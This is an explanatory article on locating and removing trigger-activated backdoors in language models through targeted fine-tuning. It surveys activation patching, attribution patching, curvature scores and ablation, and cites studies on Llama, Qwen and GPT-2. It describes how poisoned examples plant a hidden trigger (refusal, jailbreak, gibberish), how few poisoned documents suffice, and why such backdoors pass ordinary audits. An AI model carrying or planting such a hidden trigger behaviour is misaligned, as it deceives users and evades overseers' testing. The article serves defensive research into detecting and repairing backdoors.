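# Removing a backdoor from a language model by fine-tuning only selected components

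## Backdoors in language models and what counts as removing one

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a context. The trigger makes a model that otherwise answers normally do what an attacker chose, such as inserting malicious code or dropping its safety rules. One way to repair the model is to find the parts of the network that carry the backdoor and retrain only those, leaving all other weights (the model's learned numbers) unchanged.

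### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

One kind of backdoor makes a chat model refuse every request containing a certain phrase. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, call this "targeted refusal" and class it as a form of denial of service. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, built such a model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with eight billion weights. They took 1,000 instructions with answers and poisoned a tenth of them, putting the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the start of the instruction and replacing the answer with a fixed refusal. After eight training passes over this set, the model refused every test prompt that began with the phrase, even prompts from a question set outside its training data.

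Ordinary training produces this result with no special machinery. In the notation of Li and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attacker minimises

L(ordinary prompts, ordinary answers) + λ · L(triggered prompts, attacker's answers)

where L measures how badly the model predicts the answer and λ sets how much the triggered examples count. The phrase is the only thing that reliably separates the hundred refusals from the nine hundred normal answers, so training lowers the total error by tying refusal to the phrase. The contrast between the two groups matters. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that the ready-made refusal data from BackdoorLLM often produced the attacker's refusal without the trigger, especially on harmful requests. They had to add normal answers to harmless requests and genuine safety refusals, some of them with the trigger in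 the prompt, before the backdoor was clean enough to study.

An attacker can also poison other stages of training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human feedback among the vulnerable stages. Poisoning pretraining can take few documents, despite the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a trigger, though 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

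Triggers vary as much as entry points do. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples ranging from the letters "cf" in front of a film review to an exam question rewritten in mock-archaic English. Triggers based on style, syntax or meaning read more naturally than a string like "cf", so a person looking through the data is less likely to notice them.

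### Why ordinary tests miss it

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 94.5% for one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same model gave the refusal on only 2.5% of prompts without the trigger, so someone testing it without knowing the trigger would see only the lower rate.

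Benchmarks of general capability also reveal little, because they test the model on ordinary inputs that do not contain the trigger. In the running example, the poisoned Llama model and the original both scored 72.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the poisoned model scored 68.8% and the original 69.7%. Happening to use a phrase close to the trigger may not expose the backdoor either. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and phrases that resembled the trigger did not activate it.

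Crude backdoors do leave traces. When Yu and colleagues planted the same refusal backdoor in another model, Qwen-3-8B, its GSM8K score fell from 90.0% to 80.3%, though a tester would need the original score to notice the drop. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a large set of backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy hardly differed on three of four benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the differences ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. Their backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass a regular audit, since nobody would deploy it otherwise. By that standard, many of the backdoors in the literature, including their own, are easier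 cases than the real threat.

An owner also cannot rely on later training to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning may erase the backdoor, leave part of it, leave it intact or reroute it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, 4,096 numbers long in many models of seven or eight billion weights. Each layer adds to the list twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the form that Kim and colleagues use, with the letters changed,

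h_new = h_old + O·a + D·m

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the attention heads have computed, and m is the activity of the MLP's neurons. O and D are weight matrices that turn a and m into additions to the stream.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight it gives each earlier token, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In the running example, some head presumably has to move information about the phrase from the start of the prompt to the point where the answer begins. The MLP processes each token separately. Each of its neurons, also called channels, computes one number from the stream, and one column of D determines what that neuron adds back.

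A component is any part of the network that one can select and train separately, such as a head, a neuron, a weight matrix or a layer. Components differ greatly in size. In a Llama-style model with a stream of 4,096 numbers, a neuron has a row in each of two input matrices and a column in D, which makes 12,288 weights. A head 128 numbers wide has four matrices of its own, with about 2.1 million weights in total, as many as 170 neurons. Papers also differ in what they count. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, count channels in the MLPs, while Yu and colleagues call each output of any weight matrix a neuron, including those inside attention. Percentages of neurons in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

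A circuit is a set of components that together produce a given behaviour. To find one, researchers look for a small part of the network whose output on the relevant inputs is close to the full network's.

### Full, low-rank and component-restricted fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. In full fine-tuning every weight may change.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a matrix W with

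W′ = W + sBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user picks, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training updates only A and B. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. The number of trainable weights drops from d × k to r × (d + k). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. At those sizes, the number of trainable weights drops from 16,777,216 to 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original number.

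However, LoRA can change every entry of W even though it trains few weights, because the product BA has the same dimensions as W and is added to it. LoRA restricts the rank of the update but not which entries it changes.

Component-restricted fine-tuning freezes all weights outside the selected components, but lets the weights inside them change in any way that lowers the training loss. Yu and colleagues divide the model's weights into those inside the backdoor's circuit and those outside it, and minimise the training loss over the first group alone. Freezing most of a model is an old technique. For example, one of the baselines that Hu and colleagues cite retrained only the last two layers of GPT-2. Choosing components for their part in a particular behaviour is newer.

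The restricted method can train more weights than LoRA. If the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix above is the attention output matrix O, a single head 128 numbers wide accounts for 524,288 of its entries, eight times as many as the rank-8 addition has. The two methods can also be combined by applying LoRA to only a few selected matrices.

### What counts as removal

Kim and colleagues state the goal of a repair in two parts. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the backdoored model gives the answer y to the prompt x, P′ for the same probability in the repaired model, and τ(x) for the prompt with the trigger inserted. The repair should achieve

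P′(y | τ(x)) ≈ P(y | x)

P′(y | x) ≈ P(y | x)

After the repair, the model should answer a triggered prompt as it previously answered the same prompt without the trigger, and it should answer ordinary prompts as before.

In the refusal example, this means the repaired model must still refuse some requests that contain the phrase. If a user puts the phrase in front of a request for help with a poisoning, the repaired model should refuse, because the old model would have refused the same request without the phrase. A repair that destroyed the model's ability to refuse would fail.

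Both lines use the backdoored model as their standard, because the defender often has nothing else to compare against. If planting the backdoor lowered Qwen-3-8B's mathematics score by ten points, a repair can therefore fully meet the definition without recovering those points.

Each half is easy to satisfy by itself, as usually measured. An untouched model meets the ordinary-prompt condition exactly and loses no capability, but its ASR is still 100%. A model so damaged that it produces only nonsense has an ASR of zero, because it doesn't produce the attacker's refusal either. Yu and colleagues produced such a model by accident. Their method searches for the circuit by learning an on-off switch for every neuron, and in one trial they left out the step that forces the switches fully on or off during the search. Removing the neurons selected in this trial lowered the ASR to 0.0%, but it also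 lowered GSM8K from 72.5% to 0.0% and MMLU to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give.

The same experiment also scored responses to triggered prompts with ROUGE, a better check that counts word overlap with a reference answer. The backdoored model scored 2.9% because it only refused. The version with the properly chosen neurons removed scored 52.7%, close to the original model's 50.1%, and the ruined version scored zero. ASR did not distinguish between the last two. ASR has other flaws too. One is that many studies rely on lists of telltale words to recognise a refusal.

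### What the defender knows and holds

How much of this a defender can attempt depends on what they have to start with.

| What the defender has | What it makes possible | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Locating components by comparing runs with and without it; training on triggered prompts with normal answers; measuring ASR | Reconstructing the trigger, or planting known backdoors and studying the weights they change |
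| The bad behaviour | Scoring ASR; searching for a trigger that causes it | Methods that assume only that some trigger is tied to some behaviour |
| A clean reference model (the same model, known to be free of the backdoor) | Comparing weights and activity; seeing what the backdoor itself damaged | Comparing the suspect model with itself on untriggered prompts |
| Some clean data | Any repair by fine-tuning; measuring capability | Direct edits to the weights, which still need prompts to work from |
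| All the weights | Choosing any component; recording internal activity | Changes to an adapter only |

The adapter in the last row is a LoRA addition that its maker distributes separately from the main model. In Li and Kim's adapter-only setting, the defender can run the main model but cannot inspect or change it.

Clean data is the easiest requirement to meet. Li and Kim use about 200 clean examples for their final round of training, and Kim and colleagues mostly use 100 for their fine-tuning baselines. Studies differ sharply in how much they assume is known about the trigger. Kim and colleagues assume that an earlier detection step has found the trigger and its place in the prompt. Li and Kim assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and no clean reference model.

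Hughes and colleagues take a position in between, assuming a defender who knows the attacker's objective and has the weights, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. They argue that defence is impossible without knowing the objective, because a normal model has many harmless switches that look like backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt reliably changes the language of the answer. This argument is strong for detection but weaker for removal, since Li and Kim greatly reduced the ASR of several kinds of backdoor without being told what any of them did. However, the researchers who scored those repairs knew the triggers. A real defender without them could carry out the same repair but couldn't directly measure whether it had worked.

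### Why change only a few weights

Three reasons make the restricted approach attractive, and all of them are hypotheses to test.

The most obvious advantage of fine-tuning only selected components is that it takes less memory. Common training methods store running averages for every weight that isn't frozen. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, largely by avoiding this storage, and freezing most components should bring a similar saving. But finding the right components also takes computing resources. Li and Kim's method trains six pairs of extra models to find them, which could easily use more resources than the repair saves.

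A narrower update might also disturb the model's other behaviour less. Kim and colleagues criticise existing defences for changing a model's answers to harmless prompts while removing the backdoor. Updating fewer weights does not guarantee smaller changes to those answers. Every later layer takes input from the residual stream, so a large change to a few early neurons can spread through the model.

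Fine-tuning only a known set of components also makes the repair easier to inspect. A reviewer can restore the pre-repair weights one component at a time and see whether the backdoor comes back. Full fine-tuning changes billions of weights slightly, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered.

These hopes all depend on the backdoor being confined to a small part of the network, and the evidence for that is conflicting. Yu and colleagues removed the refusal backdoor from Llama by switching off 0.42% of its neurons, using a broad definition of a neuron. Li and Kim, using a different model and test, found backdoors stored redundantly across many MLP layers.

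## Locating the components that carry the backdoor

A defender who wants to retrain only the components that carry a backdoor first has to find them. Researchers do this by changing one component's activity and measuring what happens to the backdoor behaviour. Comparing the model's activity with and without the trigger does not narrow the search much, because information about the trigger is present almost everywhere, including in places that may have no influence on the answer. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise triggered prompts from the residual stream. From layer 1 onwards, the classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate in two models and for three kinds of backdoor.

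### Activation patching

The standard test of this kind is activation patching. It uses two versions of a prompt, one with the trigger and a clean one without it.

1. Run the model on the triggered prompt and save the activation (the output) of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and note the probability of the attacker's answer.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. All later layers compute their activations from the altered residual stream.
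4. Note the new probability of the attacker's answer. The change since step 2 is the component's effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

One can also copy in the other direction, from the clean run into the triggered run, and measure how far the probability falls. The two directions can rank components differently. Suppose a model refuses any request that begins "Current year: 2024", and a user asks for a scrambled egg recipe. The probability of refusal is 0.02 on the clean prompt and 0.95 on the triggered one. The table gives invented results for three heads.

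| Head | Refusal probability, triggered activation copied into clean run | Change | Refusal probability, clean activation copied into triggered run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | +0.30 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.22 | +0.20 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.55 |

Copying into the clean run ranks head A first and C last, while copying into the triggered run ranks C first. In this invented model, A and B both signal that the trigger is present, and either is nearly enough on its own, so replacing only one has little effect. C strengthens their signal but does nothing without it. Testing heads one at a time also misses the effect of replacing A and B together, which would bring the probability back to 0.02.

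The choice of clean prompt also matters, because deleting the trigger changes the prompt's length, and some components may react to any odd phrase. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by comparing real triggers with fake ones. They studied the Gaperon models, whose makers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French or German. For each language, Lasnier and colleagues wrote ten fake Latin sequences with the same number of tokens as the real one, then copied activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs.

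Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers and found that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. When they patched individual heads, at most ten stood out. They then repeated the test with ordinary French and German text in place of the trigger. Depending on the model and language, between three and six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten for ordinary text, far more than would be expected by chance. A head with a high score for the backdoor may therefore also have a useful function, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that simply ablating such heads could damage general capability.

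### Ranking heads by causal indirect effect

Yu and colleagues used activation patching to rank every attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first planted three backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model. One changes the category the model assigns to a news article, one produces a fixed refusal, and one makes the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak backdoor).

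Their score for a head is its causal indirect effect, or CIE. With the notation slightly simplified,

CIE = P(y′ | x, a = ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here x is a clean prompt, y′ is the attacker's answer and n is the number of tokens in that answer. The head's activation at the last token of the prompt is a, and ā is the average of that activation over 96 triggered prompts. Averaging removes whatever is particular to a single prompt. The power 1/n corrects for length, since a long answer has a tiny total probability even if each of its tokens is likely. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, and the tenth root brings this back to 0.5. A head's final score is its average CIE over many clean prompts.

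Using probability instead of ASR saves computation, because the model can compute the probability of a known answer in one pass, while measuring ASR requires generating each answer token by token.

Most heads scored close to zero. The strongest head that Yu and colleagues mention, in layer 30 of Llama, raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20%. To check the ranking, they ablated the top heads together by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the attack success rate on triggered prompts.

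| Model and backdoor | No heads ablated | 1 head | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news category | 100.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8% | 60.9% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, news category | 91.9% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
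| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

According to the paper's abstract and the ICML conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, ablating about 3% of heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. This result holds for two of the six cases, the news and jailbreak backdoors in Llama, where 32 heads are about 3% of the total. In the other four, ablating 32 heads lowered ASR by 9% to 67% of its starting value.

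Part of the gap may come from the difference between the two tests. CIE measures whether a head can push a clean prompt towards the attacker's answer, while ablation measures whether the triggered answer depends on the head. If many heads carry the same signal, as A and B do in the invented example, each can have a high CIE even though the backdoor works without it. Setting a head to zero can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor, which might explain why the ASR of Qwen's fixed refusal rose again between 16 and 32 heads. An answer counts towards the ASR for this backdoor only if it contains the exact refusal sentence, so a reworded refusal would be wrongly counted as a success for the ablation.

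A further experiment gives better evidence that the top heads carry something specific to the backdoor. Yu and colleagues added up the average triggered activations of the top 32 heads and subtracted the sum from the residual stream at one layer. At the best layer, this lowered the ASR of Llama's fixed-refusal backdoor from 100% to 4.7%, while subtracting sums from randomly chosen heads lowered it only to 89.8%. Subtraction may have worked better than zeroing the same heads because it also cancels the same signal when it comes from elsewhere. The method was weaker on Qwen, where the jailbreak backdoor still had an ASR of 55.9%.

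The kind of ablation may also matter. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced a head's attention pattern with equal weights on every token, so the head still passed on information but could no longer favor particular tokens. Doing this to single heads in the most important layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In *Backdoor Attribution*, zeroing the top-ranked head in the same base model lowered ASR by less than four points. The two backdoored models came from separate training runs, so the type of ablation may not be the only cause of the difference.

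### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for each component on each prompt. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing them all on 1,000 prompts takes about a million runs. It also has more than 350,000 MLP neurons, so exact patching of every neuron on that many prompts is impractical.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes. In the form that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give,

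estimated effect = ∇M · (a′ − a)

M is the score of interest, such as the log-probability of the attacker's answer. a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation, evaluated at a. The defender runs both prompts to record the activations, then makes one backward pass, as in training, to get the gradient for every component in the model.

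The estimate is a first-order approximation, which extends a curve in a straight line from its slope at one point. Suppose head A's activation is a single number, 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the triggered one. Near a refusal probability of 0.02, the curve is almost flat, with a slope of, say, 0.03. The estimated effect is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, but the true effect was 0.30 because the curve gets steeper further along. Scoring with log-odds instead of probability would remove the error in this simple case, but in a real network, later layers add curvature that no choice of score fully removes.

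Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on the five most influential components in 14 combinations of model and task, and found that it ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on recalling facts. Such errors can also change which components are selected. One head in the small model GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

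*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons a gradient-based estimate can miss an important component. An attention head that gives nearly all its attention to one token has a gradient close to zero, even if a large change would redirect its attention. A component's positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either one can hide the component. Both could plausibly occur with a backdoor, for example if a head attends almost entirely to the trigger.

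The method can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used it to score the connections between components, and the estimates matched exact patching only weakly (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects. The paper still found the method useful for finding circuits.

A search for the components that carry a backdoor can also pick out ones that only help produce its output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's output to French. It examined features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model, and estimated the effect of removing each one by multiplying its activation by the gradient. In late layers, some features scored highly because they helped produce French words, although changing them did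 not control the backdoor. A defender who trained only those components might damage the model's French and leave the trigger working.

The usual remedy is to screen all components with attribution patching, then measure the effects of a shortlist exactly. This removes false positives but doesn't recover components that the screening missed. AtP* also patches random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect missed among them.

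Zhang and Wang's alternative is to estimate how strongly the curve bends, at the cost of one more backward pass. If H is the matrix of second derivatives and δ is a′ − a, the estimate becomes

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The size of the added term relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning score. It flagged the misranked GPT-2 head, and the correction raised that head from 27th to 12th place. A version of the correction that moves from a to a′ in five small steps cut the error from 20% to 4% on one Llama task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. When activation differences are large, a single correction can increase the error. In one test on Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while the five-step version lowered it to 18%.

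*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in attribution patching's estimates in a test on GPT-2. Most estimates were therefore sound, and measuring a few components exactly could correct much of the error.

### Curvature scores

Patching changes a component's activity, but fine-tuning changes its weights. Curvature scores measure how sensitive the model's output is to those weights. Curvature is high if a slight change to a weight matrix greatly alters the output probabilities, and the matrix is in a flat region if they hardly change.

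Fisher information is one such measure. For a single weight w it is

F(w) = average of (∂ log P(y | x) / ∂w)²

The average is over prompts x and answers y drawn from the model's predictions. Changing the weight by a small amount ε shifts the output probabilities by about ½F(w)ε², as measured by a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes that many researchers use the dataset's answers instead of the model's. This gives a different quantity, the empirical Fisher, which can behave very differently when used to guide training.

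Weights also interact, so a full account needs an entry for every pair of them. For one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that would be about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces them with two much smaller tables:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

A records how the inputs to the matrix vary together, and G does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of G multiplies the whole of A. Together, A and G have about 34 million entries. The approximation treats inputs and gradients as unrelated, which is only roughly true. The version in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) that treats each layer as a separate block also ignores interactions between layers.

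In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) combined these K-FAC scores with activation patching to choose which modules to repair in poisoned copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with triggers at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. Combining the two makes sense because curvature alone does not distinguish a matrix that carries the backdoor from one that the model needs for grammar, which will also have a high score.

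The text used to collect the statistics therefore matters a great deal. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, collected K-FAC statistics for a model with seven billion weights from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. They split each matrix into directions, which are combinations of its weights, and ordered these by curvature. The model relied more on the flat, low-curvature directions for passages it had memorised word for word than for other text. Each memorised passage has high curvature in some direction, but the direction differs between passages, so each of these directions looks flat when curvature is averaged over the whole dataset.

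A backdoor resembles a memorised passage in that ordinary text rarely or never activates it. If the resemblance holds, curvature measured on ordinary text would give the backdoor's weights a low score, and a defender would need triggered prompts to find them. Even on triggered prompts, a backdoor could appear insensitive to small changes in its weights if it is so well trained that the model is almost certain to refuse. For a choice between two answers, Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them, and this factor falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

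### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the defender must already have and in how finely they can divide the model. The table also includes two approaches mentioned earlier: the learned on-off switches that Yu and colleagues use in *SafeSeek*, and direct comparison with the weights of a clean reference model.

| Method | Trigger | Bad output | Gradients | Clean reference model | Main cost | Unit it returns |
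|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No | No | One run per component and prompt | Layers and heads; neurons only from a shortlist |
| Ablation | Yes | Yes | No | No | One run per component or group and prompt; more if scored by ASR | Layers, heads or groups |
| Attribution patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts | Any component, including neurons |
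| Curvature (K-FAC) | Only to focus on triggered prompts | No | Yes | No | Forward and backward passes over a text sample; two tables per matrix | Weight matrices, or directions within them |
| Learned switches | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A training run | Heads or neurons |
| Weight comparison | No | No | No | Yes | One subtraction per weight | Any set of weights |

Most of these methods require knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can plant known backdoors instead, or look for attention heads in the same layer that behave unusually alike.

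### Does a high causal score show where to train?

The components with the highest causal scores may not be the best ones to train. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that such scores were a poor guide to where a model is best edited, though they studied facts rather than backdoors. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly, and compared where each fact appeared to be stored with where an edit could best change it.

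To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. In one example, noise on the words "Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied activations from the normal run into the noisy one, five MLP layers at a time. A layer's tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that the copied activations restore.

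The experiment used ROME to edit a fact. This method changes one MLP weight matrix by a formula so that the model gives a new, false answer. The experiment applied ROME at nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose towards its maximum.

Causal tracing effects were a poor guide to where edits would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

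ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little failure to explain, and much of the variation probably came from the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with a second dataset, a second model and other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases.

They also tried fine-tuning either one layer or five neighbouring layers, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The five-layer version could cover exactly the layers that the tracing had restored. They varied the goal too, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all combinations, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, a task that closely matches causal tracing but has little practical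 use.

Their proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. With a backdoor, training could likewise suppress the attacker's answer by changing a component that played no part in producing it, so suppressing the answer does not confirm that the defender found the right component.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to backdoors. Hase and colleagues studied short factual sentences and whole MLP layers, and they caution against extending their conclusions to other kinds of knowledge or other methods. Of their tasks, erasing a fact is the most similar to suppressing the attacker's answer, and tracing helped little with it. Repairing a backdoor also requires restoring the model's normal answer, which resembles their task of making the model answer correctly despite the noise.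 Tracing was slightly more useful for that task, but it explained only about a further 3% of the variation.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, edits worked well across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. Gradient scores and ablation agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so locating the fact differently would probably not have helped. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts, which is a stricter test.

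A defender most needs to know whether training the selected components works better than training others. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) tested this for facts by fine-tuning sites chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching, by a manual study of how the model looks facts up, and at random, and comparing the results with training that used no localisation. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the random and attribution-patching sites used training settings tuned for causal tracing, while the manually chosen sites had their own. A similar test for backdoors would train sets of components of equal size and tune the settings separately for each set.

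The best components to train may also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) criticises the common practice of locating components only once, before training, because training changes the network that the scores describe. It reports better results from a method designed to predict where the relevant components will be, even when combined with techniques that edit weights by formula. This is a reason to recompute the scores partway through a backdoor repair.

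## Deciding whether the backdoor is confined to few components

A defender cannot determine from a ranking of components how many of them to change. If 20 attention heads carry the whole backdoor, retraining only those makes sense. If hundreds of components in every layer contribute, a restricted update will either miss some of them or include so many that it resembles full fine-tuning. Researchers have reported both situations, partly because their tests measure different things.

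### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of components is necessary if the backdoor stops working without it, and sufficient if the backdoor works with that set alone. Two hypothetical models show how much necessary and sufficient sets can differ.

In one model, a single head moves information about the trigger to the end of the prompt, where a single neuron turns it into a refusal. This chain needs both components, so ablating either one disables the backdoor. The other model has two redundant neurons, like heads A and B in the earlier patching example. Each can produce the refusal without the other, so a defender has to find both, and tests on single components can miss them.

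*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) turns the definitions of necessity and sufficiency into strict tests for LoRA adapters. A set of components passes the necessity test if ablating it lowers the ASR on the test prompts to exactly zero. It passes the sufficiency test if ablating everything else in the adapter lowers the ASR by no more than two standard errors. The sufficiency test suits adapters because the base model still works when the rest of the adapter is ablated. An ordinary model couldn't write text if everything except a few heads were ablated, so the usual substitute is activation patching from a triggered run into a clean one.

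### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, located backdoors mainly in early MLP layers. They fine-tuned two models on data with 3% poisoned examples: a toy version of GPT-2 with three layers and 338,000 weights, and GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights. In GPT-2 Medium, the trigger was a three-word phrase that made the model write toxic text. The attack success rate (ASR), which they defined as the average probability of toxicity according to a classifier, was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so this was a weak backdoor.

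They then ablated one module at a time by replacing its output with its average over prompts without the trigger. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 of GPT-2 Medium lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the attention module in any of layers 2 to 8 left the ASR at 0.23 or higher, and ablating modules after layer 8 had little effect. Ablating the first MLP lowered the ASR to zero but made the model's text incoherent. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the 0.13 for layer 3 alone. Even in this small model, no ablation of a single MLP or tested pair removed the whole backdoor and left the text coherent.

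Lamparth and Reuel tried to rebuild the backdoor's mechanism to check that they had found it. Their method, principal component projection (PCP) ablation, replaces an entire MLP with a low-rank matrix.

1. Run the model on a set of prompts, some of them with the trigger, and record the MLP's outputs.
2. Find the few directions along which these outputs vary most, a₁ to aᵣ.
3. Replace the MLP with f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ, where h is the MLP's input.
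4. Adjust the scaling factors σ until the model behaves like the original.

The replacement computes how much of each direction is present in h, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the residual stream. At rank 2, it reduces a GPT-2 Medium MLP from about 8.4 million weights to two directions and two adjustable numbers.

In the toy model, a rank-1 replacement of the first MLP reproduced the backdoor at full strength but made the model worse at predicting text overall. Lamparth and Reuel had tuned the scaling factor σ to produce this match, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Reducing σ to 60% of its fitted value disabled the backdoor and left the predictions for other kinds of input unchanged. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 raised the ASR from 0.12 to only 0.19, and other scaling factors lowered it to 0.07. Two directions per layer therefore captured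 part of this backdoor.

Lamparth and Reuel also concluded that the trigger's embeddings matter. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. The evidence in GPT-2 Medium is thin, because inserting rank-2 replacements into a clean copy of the model gave an attack success rate of 0.03, and altering the trigger's embeddings as well raised it to only 0.06.

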